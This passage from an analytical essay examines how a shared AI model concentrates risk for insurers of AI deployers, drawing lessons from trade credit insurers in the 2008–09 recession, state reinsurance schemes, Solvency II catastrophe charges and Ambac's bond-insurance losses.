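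Gordy also found that a bank can assign a fixed amount of capital to each loan, without looking at the rest of its portfolio, only if all its loans depend on a single common factor and none of them is large. A "local" factor that affects one group of borrowers is harmless if the group makes up a trivial share of the portfolio, but in the invented portfolio the group on the shared model makes up 60%.

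The AI insurer therefore cannot work out how much capital to hold against a deployer from that deployer's application form. Adding a deployer on the shared model increases the expected loss in a failure year by about $2.5 million, while adding one on another model increases it by $50,000, even if the two have identical safeguards, customers and chances of a loss. Gordy notes that bank managers resist prices that change whenever the rest of the portfolio does, because a loan that was profitable one day can be unprofitable the next. An insurance broker who needs a firm quote would presumably object too.

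### Who pays for the extra capital

The premium has the same parts as in trade credit, and *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines it in much the same way for AI agents. The calculation here leaves out running costs. The insurer holds capital equal to its tail loss minus its expected loss, and investors are assumed to want 8% a year on that capital.

| | Independent deployers | With the shared model |
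|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20 million | $20 million |
| Tail loss | $50 million | $610 million |
| Capital | $30 million | $590 million |
| Yearly cost of capital at 8% | $2.4 million | $47.2 million |
| Total premium | $22.4 million | $67.2 million |
| Premium per deployer | $56,000 | $168,000 |

The pooled premium triples, although no deployer has become more likely to have a loss. The 160 deployers on other models also pay the higher premium.

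The insurer can use the Euler principle to work out how much of the capital each group is responsible for. *Analytical Framework for Credit Portfolios. Part I* (2009) describes the principle as a way to divide a portfolio's risk among its members. It assigns each deployer a share of the tail loss equal to that deployer's expected loss in years when the portfolio loses exactly $610 million. Of the 122 losses in such a year, on average about 120.5 come from users of the shared model and 1.5 from the others.

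The 160 other deployers therefore contribute about $7 million to the tail loss, slightly less than the $8 million the insurer expects to pay them in an average year, so they need practically no extra capital. Under the principle, their premium is about $50,000 each, and the premium for each user of the shared model is about $247,000. With a pooled premium of $168,000, each deployer on another model overpays by about $118,000 a year, and each user of the shared model saves about $79,000. The subsidy totals $19 million a year.

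The pool is unlikely to last. A rival that insured only the 160 other deployers would have a tail loss of $30 million and could charge them $61,000 each. If all 160 left, the first insurer would have to raise the premium for the remaining 240 to about $246,000 each. Separating the groups would raise the deployers' combined premiums by only $1.6 million, or about 2%, so the pool offers the 160 almost nothing in return for subsidizing the others.

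A trade credit insurer can eventually spot its worse buyers in its claims data, but claims data would mislead the AI insurer. In a year without a shared failure, users of the shared model have half as many losses per deployer as the others. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a shared failure. An insurer that based its prices on those ten years would give a discount to the deployers that could ruin it, and it would estimate its expected claims at $14 million instead of $20 million.

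Trout and colleagues propose a formula that does account for accumulation. It multiplies the expected loss by adjustments for the AI system, the deployer's sector and accumulation risk, then allows for a profit margin. In the invented portfolio, the right accumulation multiplier would be about 5 for users of the shared model and 1 for everyone else. Applying a multiplier of 3.4 to every deployer would raise the same total premium but recreate the subsidy. Trout and colleagues consider accumulation the most uncertain part of the price. They think the risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly.

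### Evidence on flat prices for AI agents

The invented deployers all have the same expected loss, but real ones differ greatly. Xu and colleagues studied what happens when an insurer charges one price for every use of an AI agent. Instead, they propose trace-economic underwriting, which sets the price using the agent's trace, a log of its actions during a task.

The method scores each action on factors including how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how clearly a loss could be blamed on it. Reading a file scores zero because it changes nothing. The method then converts the scores into a probability of failure and combines this with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the insured loss.

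In one example, a coding agent fixes how a program reads dates, then updates a live customer database without a trial run. Six of its ten actions only read files. The database update raises the estimated probability of failure from 5.9% to 22.6%, which falls to 22.1% after a final check. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324 because it also includes a charge for the worst outcomes.

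To compare pricing methods, Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks for customers ranging from firms that only look up documents to firms that move money. A flat price differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, and the trace-based price differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial tasks received a subsidy of up to $55,000. When customers were allowed to leave, the low-risk ones left, and the flat premium rose towards the cost of the financial tasks.

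These subsidies follow almost entirely from the losses the researchers assumed. For each kind of task, the table multiplies the assumed probability of a loss by its assumed average size.

| Kind of task | Probability of a loss | Average loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,150 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,916 |
| Web and customer support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,340 |
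| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $287 |

The simulation draws the four kinds of task equally often, so the average expected loss is about $19,900. In the published results, a flat price at that level overcharges the three kinds with lower expected losses by $17,000 to $19,600 and undercharges financial tasks by about $55,000. The size of this subsidy depends on a guess about losses on financial tasks.

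The $569 error is also lower than we should expect on real tasks, because the simulator generated each trace from the task's true probability of failure plus some noise, which ensured that the traces would reveal that probability. Real traces are less informative. On 5,000 real coding tasks, the risk score ranked a failed task above a successful one about 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

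Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no real claims data from insurers, which is the main weakness of their work. They based loss sizes on public incidents and had an expert review 300 traces, of which 295 kept their original labels. The review checked whether the labels were sensible but did not check the dollar amounts. They present the results as evidence about which pricing method works better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

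The direction of the result is still convincing. If one kind of task costs 260 times as much to insure as another, a single price will drive away deployers who do the cheap one. Insurers don't price that crudely, though. Trout and colleagues say insurers usually adjust for a firm's size or revenue, which is a poor guide to how much it uses AI. They want insurers to get usage data from model providers, so that light users stop subsidizing heavy ones.

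But neither usage data nor traces would remove the subsidy from the 160 deployers to the 240. A trace describes one agent's behaviour and doesn't show how many other deployers would fail on the same day. Xu and colleagues add a charge for tail risk, but they calculate it from each task's own possible losses. All 400 invented deployers individually have the same possible losses, so that method would charge them all the same.

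Xu and colleagues recognize this gap and recommend a separate layer of the contract for common failures, supported by limits, reinsurance, exclusions or public money. A cap on the insurer's total exposure to each model would be one such limit.

### Other failure probabilities and shares

Nobody knows how often a widely used model will fail badly or how many deployers such a failure would hit. The next table shows the tail loss for different values of both, with 240 deployers on the shared model and an expected loss of $20 million in every case.

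| Yearly chance of a shared failure | Hits 10% of the model's users | Hits 25% | Hits 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $135 million | $315 million | $610 million |
| 2% | $140 million | $315 million | $610 million |

Once the failure is likely enough to matter, the share of users it hits has a large effect on the premium. At a 1% chance of failure, the pooled premium would be $73,000 if the failure hit 10% of the model's users and $109,000 if it hit 25%. Raising the chance of failure from 1% to 2% hardly changes the tail loss.

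In the first row, the shared failure no longer affects the calculation, because an event with a 0.25% chance is too rare to determine a loss that the insurer has a 0.5% chance of exceeding. The tail loss falls back to $50 million and the premium to $56,000, even though the insurer still has a one-in-400 chance each year of losing $600 million. Under the Euler principle, users of the shared model would then pay slightly less than everyone else, at about $55,500 against $56,800.

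Gordy warns that a tail loss of this kind does not show how large the losses beyond it are, and he considers expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, more robust. In the worst 0.5% of years, the invented insurer would lose an average of $54 million if the deployers were independent. A shared failure that hits half the model's users would raise that average to about $330 million if the failure has a 0.25% chance and $617 million if it has a 1% chance. Expected shortfall therefore reflects the rare failure, but it still depends heavily on how likely that failure is.

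Insurers will not soon be able to estimate that probability well from experience. The chance of seeing no shared failure in ten years is 98% if the true yearly probability is 0.25%, and 82% if it is 2%. Such a record would therefore be weak evidence for either figure, while the capital under the 0.5% rule could be $30 million or $590 million. Models also change every few months, so the data would come from products that deployers no longer use.

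The assumption that 60% of deployers use one model may be too high. In the Ramp payment data for August 2026, the leading model had 23% of spending. If the same share of the 400 deployers, or 92, used the shared model, and a failure with a 1% chance of happening each year hit half of them, the tail loss would be $245 million. That is still nearly five times the tail loss when deployers fail independently.

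The tripled premium and the size of the subsidy therefore depend on uncertain inputs and on the choice of risk measure. The finding that smaller caps do not help is much more robust, because in every version the cost of a shared failure depends on the total limits exposed to the model and the share of its users hit, and dividing those limits among more deployers changes neither.

The problem could still be manageable if the claims were small, as with the 10,000 losses that Kalinich warned of. The shared failure alone would cost more than the independent portfolio's $50 million tail loss only if the average claim exceeded about $417,000, or one-twelfth of the cap.

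## Trade credit insurers in the recession of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 a recession hit buyers in many industries and countries at once. Claims on trade credit insurers reached about 84% of premiums in 2009, compared with 40% to 60% before the crisis, according to ICISA figures reported by ProgramBusiness, an insurance news site. Running costs take another 20% to 40% of premiums, according to *Loss shocks and the quantity and price of private export credit insurance* (2015) by van der Veer, an economist at the Dutch central bank. On those figures, insurers spent between €1.04 and €1.24 for every euro of premium.

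In Britain, insurers paid £320 million in claims in 2009, up from £164 million in 2008, according to City A.M.'s *Trade insurers see 2009 claim numbers jump* (2010). This increase was much smaller than that in the invented AI portfolio, where the shared failure cost about 30 times the expected loss for a year. But it still made a profitable business lose money, even though the insurers had limits on their buyers.

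The insurers responded by cutting or cancelling limits on a large scale. ICISA put their total exposure at €1.8 trillion across some 20 million limits, after a fall of about 10% in 2009. The overall fall shows little about who lost cover, because an insurer can cancel its limits on struggling retailers and leave those on solid firms alone. The Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT, 2009) reported that 72% of manufacturers responding to a survey by the CBI, a British employers' group, were finding cover harder to obtain in early 2009.

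### How cutting limits reduced the losses

Many policyholders found that their contracts let the insurer cancel a limit at 24 hours' notice, according to Treasury & Risk's *buyers market in export trade credit insurance* (2013). The *Issues note on macroprudential aspects of trade credit insurance* (2022), from the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, explains that some contracts allow a grace period during which new deliveries are still covered. The premium rate usually stays fixed for a year, so an insurer that sees a recession coming can change its limits overnight but has to wait until renewal to change its price.

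Because the debts are short-term, cutting a limit soon reduces what the insurer can lose. Suppose the chain of shops owes the furniture manufacturer €500,000 for steady deliveries on 60-day terms when the insurer cancels the limit. If the chain pays on time, the insured debt halves in 30 days and is gone in 60. But if it starts paying every invoice 30 days late, the insured debt stays at €500,000 for the first 30 days and takes 90 days to disappear.

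Early signs of trouble, such as late payments, make cuts to credit limits more effective. In the earlier portfolio of 10,000 buyers, a once-in-200-years recession caused 550 defaults that cost €27.5 million. If the insurer had a month's warning on 60% of the defaulting buyers and cancelled their limits, it would halve its loss on each of them. Its total claims would fall by 30% to €19.25 million, still nearly twice the €10 million it expects in an average year. An AI insurer would get a similar benefit only if it learned of a model's faults well before the claims arrived.

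Insurers depend heavily on this right because they hold little capital relative to the cover they offer. Van der Veer puts the exposure of the global insurers in 2013 at about 200 times their shareholders' equity, even after reinsurance. At that ratio, losses that exceeded premiums and reserves by 0.5% of the exposure would use up all the equity.

The insurer cannot know which buyers will fail, though, so it also cancels limits on many that would have survived.

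### The complaint that the cuts deepened the recession

A supplier that loses its cover can keep selling at its own risk, stop selling, or demand payment in advance. Suppose the chain of shops owes its insured suppliers €15 million on 60-day terms, and all of them start demanding cash. The chain then has to pay for new deliveries immediately while it is still paying for the old ones, so it needs an extra €15 million within two months. This could bankrupt a chain that could otherwise have survived the recession.

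An insurer that cuts a buyer's limit can help cause the failure it fears, whereas cancelling a fire policy doesn't make the building more likely to burn. Suppliers may also struggle to find cover elsewhere, because three insurers held over 60% of the world market in 2020, according to the ESRB.

A critic quoted in Accountancy Age's *Only £18m of £5bn trade credit war chest used* complained that insurers had pulled policies "en masse" and left businesses to "risk everything". The ESRB cites van der Veer's estimate that the withdrawal of cover caused 5% to 9% of the fall in world exports during the crisis. If that is right, the cuts did real damage, but more than 90% of the fall had other causes.

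The insurers denied that their market had failed. A Chase Cambria article giving their side describes "a fast, severe and necessary adjustment". ICISA said that exposure had fallen in line with trade. Accountancy Age's *Trade credit insurers* reports that British insurers covered £302.5 billion of turnover in 2008, up from £282 billion in 2007. Export credit insurance fell less than trade did, according to VoxEU's *Export credit agencies to the rescue of trade finance*, which uses data from members of the Berne Union, an association of credit insurers.

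These totals do not settle the argument. Sellers want more cover in a recession, so if cover falls in proportion to trade, some sellers probably can't get the cover they want. The Berne Union's members also include state agencies, which may have increased their cover while private insurers reduced theirs. The British figures measure insured turnover, which can rise even while insurers cut limits on the buyers sellers worry about most.

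The evidence from Belgium at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic is clearer. Insurers' exposure there fell from about €40 billion at the end of 2019 to €31 billion in March 2020. After the government introduced a support scheme in April, cover returned to roughly its old level, even though the pandemic was still depressing trade. The ESRB concludes that the insurers' own choices caused the swing, rather than changes in trade, and it is hard to explain both the fall and the rapid recovery any other way.

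One remedy would be for insurers to sell more non-cancellable limits. Policies with such limits exist, but they cost more because the insurer charges for the risk that it cannot reduce its exposure in a recession. They also give the seller less reason to watch its buyers. ICISA objects that a general switch to such policies would price out many businesses and drive some insurers from the market. It also argues that cancelling a limit protects the seller, who bears part of any loss. Even a non-cancellable limit stops covering new deliveries once the buyer is late in paying for earlier ones.

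Ordinary trade credit insurance is therefore cheap partly because the insurer can withdraw cover. If an insurer copied the premiums and caps but promised AI deployers a full year of cover, that cover would cost more to provide.

### How one global insurer responded to losses

Van der Veer studied records from 1992 to 2006 of one of the three largest trade credit insurers. Each record gives the insured exports, premiums and claims for one year of trade from one country to another, such as Germany to France. The main sample has 4,759 records and spans 23 exporting and 122 importing countries. In the median record, the insurer covered 5.3% of the exports.

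The study relates the share of exports that the insurer covered to its claims ratio, which is claims divided by premiums:

ln(insured share) = a + b + c − 0.11 × ln(claims ratio)

For German exports to France, the term a stands for permanent features of that pair, such as distance. The term b stands for anything that affected German exports to all countries in a given year, and c for anything that affected French imports from all countries that year. The coefficient of −0.11 therefore measures how the insurer reacted when claims on this route were unusually high. A second equation relates the premium rate to claims per euro of insured exports, with a coefficient of 0.04.

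Van der Veer reports that a doubling of claims cut the insured share by about 11% and raised premiums by about 4%. These figures treat the coefficients as if they scaled linearly up to a 100% change. Under the equation, a doubling multiplies the insured share by 2 to the power of −0.11, or 0.927, so the share falls by about 7%. The same calculation gives a rise of about 3% in the premium rate. The table shows both sets of estimates, along with results for records in which the insurer lost money.

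| Records | Fall in insured share, as published | Fall for an exact doubling | Rise in premium rate, as published | Rise for an exact doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Claims above 80% of premiums | 20% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Largest losses | 36% | 22% | 11% | 8% |

The insurer relied much more on reducing cover than on raising its price. One likely reason is price competition, because the large insurers sell very similar policies. Another is that an insurer can cut limits at any time but usually has to wait a year to change the premium rate. The insurer reacted more strongly when it was losing money. The higher premiums disappeared within a year, and the insured share recovered in the second year.

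The equation may overstate the reaction. Claims often arrive months after the insured sale, so if the insurer's business on a route shrinks for some unrelated reason, its premiums may fall before its claims do. The fall in the insured share would then raise the claims ratio, rather than result from it. But sellers probably want more insurance after a run of defaults, so falling demand is unlikely to explain the result.

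A bigger limitation is that the data end before the crisis, and that b and c remove the effects of recessions. If many French buyers fail and claims rise on exports to France from every country, c absorbs the rise. We can therefore learn from the study how the insurer responds to trouble on one route, but much less about how it responds to trouble on all of them.

The best hint about the wider response comes from 119 extreme losses, which were large relative to all the premiums the insurer collected in the exporting country. After an extreme loss on German exports to France, for example, the insurer also became quicker to cut cover on German exports to other countries. A doubling of claims on those other routes normally reduced the insured share by about 6%, but after an extreme loss elsewhere it reduced it by about 14%. (The published figures are roughly 10% and 20%.)

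Van der Veer suggests that a large loss uses up capital and leaves the insurer less able to bear risk anywhere. The result is only marginally significant for the 48 most extreme losses, and the effect is about half as large under a looser definition of a large loss, which includes 238 losses. If the explanation is right, a severe loss on one group of buyers can reduce cover for sellers who never dealt with them.

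### State support in 2009 and 2020

The British government launched a scheme in May 2009 to top up cover that insurers had reduced. It offered up to £5 billion of cover, but by the end of the year sellers had taken only £18.6 million, less than 0.4% of that amount, according to the National Audit Office (2010).

The scheme was late and expensive. Thompson (2009) reported in *Boost for business as credit insurance top-up extended* that it at first accepted only sellers whose insurers had reduced their cover since April 1, although many had had their cover cut months earlier. In June the government backdated eligibility to October 2008. Only 52 companies had benefited by the time of a later round of changes, which halved the premium from 2% to 1% and raised the maximum cover from £1 million to £2 million, according to CMS's *Further changes to Government credit insurance top-up scheme*.

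The top-up originally cost 2% for at most six months of cover, or about 4% a year. By comparison, the furniture manufacturer's ordinary premium of €100,000 is about 1.2% of the €8.2 million its customers owe on an average day. The top-up also did not help sellers who had lost all their cover. Fabrice Desnos, who ran the British business of the insurer Euler Hermes, told Accountancy Age that the scheme could have been broader, but that the government did not want to replace the private market.

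The government designed the scheme to break even and made insurers take the first loss, according to the National Audit Office's *Support to business during a recession* (2010). Those terms protected taxpayers but also help explain why so few sellers benefited.

In 2020 the British government reinsured the insurers so that they would keep their limits in place. In the earlier recession it had instead sold extra cover to individual sellers.

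| | 2009 scheme | 2020 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Topped up cover that insurers had reduced | Reinsured the insurers' claims |
| Announced maximum | £5 billion of cover | £10 billion of claims |
| Cover provided | £18.6 million | About £210 billion |

The government agreed to pay 90% of claims up to £3 billion and all claims between £3 billion and £10 billion, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2020), a site that republishes parliamentary records. The insurers together could lose no more than £300 million on the first £10 billion of claims. That £10 billion was about 31 times what British insurers had paid in 2009. In return, the insurers had to forgo profits on the guaranteed business and pay no dividends or senior bonuses from it.

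The scheme, which ended in June 2021, protected an estimated £575 billion of turnover at more than half a million businesses, according to the *Joint statement on the closure of the Trade Credit Reinsurance scheme* (2021).

Under the ministerial terms, the scheme would lose taxpayers money if claims exceeded 65% of premiums, before counting the government's own costs. From every £100 of premiums, the government took £90 and gave back £31.50 for the insurers' costs, so it kept £58.50 and paid 90% of claims. At the 2009 claims ratio of 84%, it would have lost about £17 on every £100 of premiums.

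That loss probably did not happen. Company insolvencies in Europe fell in 2020 because governments were also supporting businesses directly. ICISA says Germany's scheme made a profit for taxpayers and that anecdotal evidence from other countries is similar. But the British, French and German governments all refused to give InsuranceERM their schemes' total premiums and claims for its article *Covid-19 trade credit reinsurance schemes remain a mystery*. A British minister said in an answer published on Parallel Parliament that it would be wrong to disclose the results while claims could still arrive.

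The guarantee may have been necessary even if claims were low, because without it insurers might have cut their limits, as they had started to do in Belgium, and the cuts might have caused further failures. In the United States, which had no comparable scheme, cover fell by about 14% in 2020, according to an estimate the ESRB cites. Atradius, which operated largely in countries with such schemes, reduced its exposure by 8.6%, although part of that fall came from lower sales by its policyholders.

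Twelve EU governments adopted schemes in 2020 and 2021, with combined maximum volumes of about €59 billion, of which Germany accounted for €30 billion. Most of the schemes required insurers to avoid mass cuts but let them withdraw cover from individual buyers close to insolvency. The state thus took on most of the risk of a general recession, while the insurers kept judging buyers one at a time.

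The ESRB worries that insurers and sellers will now expect a rescue and prepare less for the next crisis. It suggests agreeing on the terms of public reinsurance in advance, perhaps with the state paying only after claims pass a fixed share of premiums. That would make the support more predictable, but insurers might still take more risk if the state bears the worst losses.

### Capital for a recession under Solvency II

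EU law also treats the failure of large buyers and a general recession as separate problems. Solvency II, the EU's rules on insurers' capital, aims to make each insurer hold enough to survive all but the worst one year in 200. An insurer can use its own approved model or a standard formula. For catastrophe losses in credit insurance, the standard formula is

capital = √(D² + R²)

where D is the charge for large defaults and R is the charge for a recession. EIOPA's *Credit and suretyship risk sub-module*, from the EU insurance regulator's online rulebook, gives the formula, which also applies to guarantees that a firm will fulfil a contract.

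To calculate D, the insurer assumes that its two largest exposures default together and that it loses 10% of the sum insured on each. To calculate R, it assumes an immediate loss equal to all the premiums it will earn over the next 12 months. The regulator, EIOPA, confirms in *Q&A 2119* (2020) that this means the whole premium income, not just the profit on it. The insurer can reduce both charges with suitable reinsurance, according to EIOPA's *Q&A 2017* (2019).

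These rules are still in force. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026), published that February, amends many of the capital rules but leaves the credit insurance charges unchanged. Britain's own rulebook has the same two charges, set out in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *3A23 Credit And Suretyship Risk Sub-Module* (2024).

Suppose an insurer expects to earn €100 million in premiums and its two largest exposures are €150 million each. Before reinsurance, D is 10% of €300 million, or €30 million, and R is €100 million. The formula gives a capital requirement of about €104.4 million. If the insurer halves its limits on those two buyers and they remain its two largest exposures, D falls to €15 million and the requirement falls to about €101.1 million, a reduction of only 3%. The recession charge, R, doesn't change unless premiums do.

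Regulators would have little reason to add the second charge if they expected limits on individual buyers to control recession losses. Benkhalfa (2020), in *COVID-19*, a paper for the actuarial firm Milliman, likewise explains that credit insurance has its own catastrophe charge to capture recession risk.

The recession charge is an immediate loss of 100% of premiums, more than twice the rise in claims in 2009, which was between 24 and 44 percentage points of premiums. Claims would have risen further in 2009 if insurers had not cut limits, but nobody knows by how much. The comparison may therefore make the charge look more severe than it is.

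Using premiums to measure the risk also means that when a pooled premium becomes too low, the insurer has too little income and its capital requirement falls as well. According to van der Veer, average premium rates fell by 29% between 2005 and 2007. Under today's formula, the recession charge for an insurer with unchanged exposure would have fallen by 29% just before the recession.

More generally, the ESRB notes that regulators and insurers base capital requirements on past losses, which were lower because insurers cut limits in earlier crises. The requirements are therefore sufficient only if insurers cut limits again. An insurer that kept all its limits in place through a severe recession could meet every capital rule at the start and still run out of money.

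## Bond insurers in 2007 and 2008, whose limits on each issuer missed the housing market

Trade credit insurers choose their own limits on buyers, while bond insurers have to obey limits set by law. Ambac, one of the largest bond insurers, lost $3.2 billion in 2007, although it reported that it met all of its legal limits at the end of that year.

A bond insurer, also called a financial guarantee insurer, promises to pay the interest and principal on a bond if the borrower doesn't. Ambac's *Form 10-K* for 2007 describes the guarantee as "unconditional and irrevocable". If a town with a middling credit rating buys a guarantee from an insurer with the top rating (triple-A), the town's bonds become triple-A too, and investors accept a lower interest rate. The town gains as long as the interest it saves exceeds the premium. In *Bond insurance*, his testimony to Congress for the Federal Reserve,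 Parkinson (2008) put the total insured by nine US companies at about $2.5 trillion, including more than half of all US municipal bonds.

### Little capital and no way to cancel

Ambac guaranteed $524 billion of principal at the end of 2007, according to Ambac's *Prospectus Supplement* (2008). Its shareholders' equity a year earlier was $6.2 billion, about 1.2% of that principal.

This looked like enough because towns rarely default and can usually raise taxes or fees. From 2003 to 2006, Ambac's losses came to about 9% of its premiums, a far smaller share than trade credit insurers usually pay out. A default also costs a bond insurer little at first, because the insurer covers each payment only as it falls due. If a town stops paying on a new $100 million, 20-year bond at 5% interest, the insurer owes about $8 million a year instead of $100 million at once.

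A bond insurer, unlike a trade credit insurer, can't withdraw its cover when it becomes worried. Ambac's guarantees had an average of 14 years left to run, and it had to honour each one until the bond was repaid, unless it could persuade the holder to give up the guarantee for cash.

### What New York's law counts as one risk

Article 69 of New York's insurance law applies to every bond insurer licensed in the state. The New York State Senate's *Section 6904 Limitations* (2023) gives the current text, which may differ slightly from the 2007 version. The law limits each risk, after subtracting collateral and reinsurance, to a share of the insurer's capital, meaning its surplus of assets over liabilities plus a contingency reserve for bad times.

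| Kind of debt | What counts as one risk | Limit as a share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal bonds | Bonds from one entity, backed by one source of revenue | 10% for average yearly payments, and 75% for unpaid principal if the country has a high credit rating |
| Asset-backed securities | Each issue by a single entity | 10% for average yearly payments or one-ninth of unpaid principal, whichever is less |
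| Most other debt | Debt of one entity, backed by one source of revenue | 10% for unpaid principal |

Asset-backed securities are bonds repaid from a pool of loans or other assets. The limit on guaranteeing them is generous. An insurer with $6 billion of capital can guarantee $5.4 billion of a single issue, because only a ninth of that, $600 million, counts toward the limit.

The rule also treats every issue as a separate risk, so two issues backed by home loans that one lender made in the same year and the same cities count as two risks. The law does guard against legal links between pools. If an issuer has debts backed by several pools, creditors of the other pools generally must not have a competing claim on the pool behind the insured issue. That protection does not help if homeowners in different pools stop paying for the same reason.

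Article 69 also sets aggregate limits. The insurer's capital must equal at least 1/300 of the municipal debt it guarantees, plus 1/150 of its investment-grade asset-backed securities (those with a low risk of default) and 1/50 of the riskier ones. Counting only principal, $72 billion of investment-grade mortgage securities requires about $480 million of capital, the same as $72 billion of investment-grade securities divided among student loans, car loans and aircraft leases. The insurer adds up the requirements without a correlation term like the one in the formula for the invented AI portfolio.

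### From municipal bonds to bundles of home loans

By September 2007, the bond insurers had guaranteed more than $1 trillion of asset-backed securities, according to Parkinson. About $200 billion of this was backed directly by US mortgages and home-equity loans. Another $125 billion was in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) that contained securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). At Ambac, US asset-backed securities and similar deals made up half of new guarantees in 2006, while US municipal bonds made up only 35%.

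Suppose a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells the pool to investors in layers, one of which bears any losses between 5% and 10% of the pool. A CDO of this kind buys that layer from 100 such pools and divides its own losses into layers too. The bond insurer guarantees only the safest, "super-senior" layer, which loses money only if the CDO loses more than 30% of its value.

If each pool independently has a 5% chance of wiping out its layer, and the layer otherwise loses nothing, the CDO should expect to lose five of its 100 layers. The chance that it loses more than 30 is well below one in a trillion. But if house prices fall nationwide and every pool loses 8%, each layer loses 60% of its value, and so does the CDO. Its super-senior layer then loses 43%.

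These numbers are invented, but Parkinson explains that such severe losses had seemed remote. By February 2008 they no longer seemed remote for CDOs of subprime loans made between late 2005 and 2007. Ambac had also guaranteed some "CDO-squared" deals, which bundle layers of other CDOs and so rely again on the same assumption of independence.

### Ambac's exposures and losses

At the end of 2007, Ambac's guarantees covered 16,927 issues. The largest single risk was $3.1 billion of California state bonds, or 0.6% of the total. An insurer that looked only at individual issuers would have considered this portfolio very well spread.

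Ambac had guaranteed $43.1 billion of US mortgage and home-equity securities and $29.1 billion of US CDOs with more than a quarter of their assets in mortgage securities. The total of $72.2 billion was nearly 12 times its equity at the end of 2006, so an 8.6% loss on these guarantees would have used it all up.

Many of the separate issues also depended on one company, the mortgage lender Countrywide, which collected payments on the loans behind $13.8 billion of the insured securities. That was more than four times Ambac's largest single risk. Countrywide's position was a little like that of an AI provider whose customers each have a separate limit with the insurer.

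Ambac's breakdown by location could also mislead. It listed $53.4 billion of exposure in California, but put $79.5 billion of mortgage and other asset-backed securities in a separate row that wasn't broken down by state. The California total therefore left out any Californian home loans in that row.

Ambac had provided most of its CDO cover through credit derivatives, which work much like insurance, but it had to revalue them as market conditions changed. The table shows the results at the end of 2007.

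| What the contracts covered | Amount guaranteed | Estimated loss | Loss per $100 guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDOs of asset-backed securities | $26.7 billion | $3.8 billion | $14 |
| CDOs of other CDOs | $2.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $76 |
| Pools of corporate loans | $20.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $1 |
| Other | $16.3 billion | $0.1 billion | $1 |

The first two rows, where mortgage securities were concentrated, account for 44% of the amount guaranteed and 94% of the loss. Largely because of these losses, Ambac's equity fell from $6.2 billion to $2.3 billion in a year. The legal limits depend on its surplus under insurance regulators' accounting rules, which fell by only $381 million.

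The losses in the table are changes in estimated value, not claims. Ambac expected to pay only about $1.1 billion on the contracts, and it paid about $9 million in claims of all kinds in January 2008. In February, Ambac told Congress that its challenge was keeping its ratings stable, not meeting its obligations. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008) noted that most of the possible payouts were still in the future.

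Ambac's defence looked much weaker a year later. It lost another $5.6 billion in 2008, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Ambac 4Q Results Lead to Moody's Review* (2009). Even under the regulators' rules it lost $4 billion, according to a separate PropertyCasualty360 report (2009), and it ended the year with a $1.6 billion surplus only because it had raised $2 billion of new capital. By then, 36% of its mortgage guarantees and 84% of its guarantees on CDOs of asset-backed securities were below investment grade, according to The Bond Buyer's *Ambac*. It had also paid $1.85 billion, about 38 cents on the dollar, to cancel guarantees on $4.9 billion of CDOs.

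Ambac recorded a loss of about $1 billion on a $1.4 billion CDO-squared deal built from CDO layers with high AA ratings, most of which fell below investment grade, according to *Ambac clears deck of $1.4 billion CDO-squared*. If the limit for asset-backed securities applied, this deal would have counted as at most $156 million.

A bond insurer can lose its business long before it runs out of money, because its customers are paying for its rating. The rating agency S&P downgraded Ambac and its competitor MBIA in 2008, citing worsening US mortgages and related CDOs, according to *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit*. Ambac's *Form 10-K* for 2008 reports almost no new guarantees since November 2007. In early 2009, MBIA moved its $553 billion of US municipal guarantees into a separate company so that losses on its other business could not directly affect them.

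### What New York's regulator concluded and changed

Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, described his response in *Bond Insurance* (2008), testimony to the same congressional hearing as Parkinson's. He first wanted new capital. His department had quickly licensed a new bond insurer owned by Berkshire Hathaway, and MBIA had added $2.5 billion of capital in two months. If the insurers could not be kept intact, he would consider letting them split up to protect holders of municipal bonds from the mortgage losses.

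Dinallo also concluded that "total reliance on the rating agencies is not prudent" and that regulators might need to analyse the insurers' risks themselves. He suggested limiting how much the insurers could guarantee relative to their capital and restricting guarantees of volatile products such as CDO-squared deals.

In September 2008, his department issued Circular Letter No. 19, a set of best practices for bond insurers. It called for more capital and for limits on single risks, according to Mondaq's *New York State Insurance Department Intends to Regulate a Portion of Credit* (2008). The department expected insurers to follow the practices only for new business, starting January 1, 2009, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Insurance Department to Regulate* (2008). Another law firm, Cahill, called the letter an "after-the-fact effort" in *New York State Insurance Department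 Published Guidelines for Financial Guaranty Insurers* (2008). That seems fair, since Ambac had announced in March that it would stop guaranteeing mortgage securities and CDOs.

More capital would have helped Ambac absorb losses from any cause. Tighter limits on single risks would have helped much less, because its largest single risk was already only 0.6% of the portfolio. A later New York State Senate bill, *An Act to amend the insurance law*, proposed replacing Article 69 with rules for "credit default insurance corporations". But Article 69 still governs financial guarantee insurance, and the limits in Section 6904 still do not cap an insurer's total exposure to house prices or any other common cause of loss.

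### How much of the blame belongs to shared exposure

Assured Guaranty, another bond insurer, did much better than Ambac in the same housing market. It absorbed almost $300 million of losses on its guarantees in 2008 and still reported operating earnings of $74.5 million. Its insurers are also subject to Article 69, according to its presentation to US regulators, so the law did not force anyone into Ambac's position. Assured may have chosen safer deals or guaranteed fewer mortgages, but its overall results don't show which mattered more.

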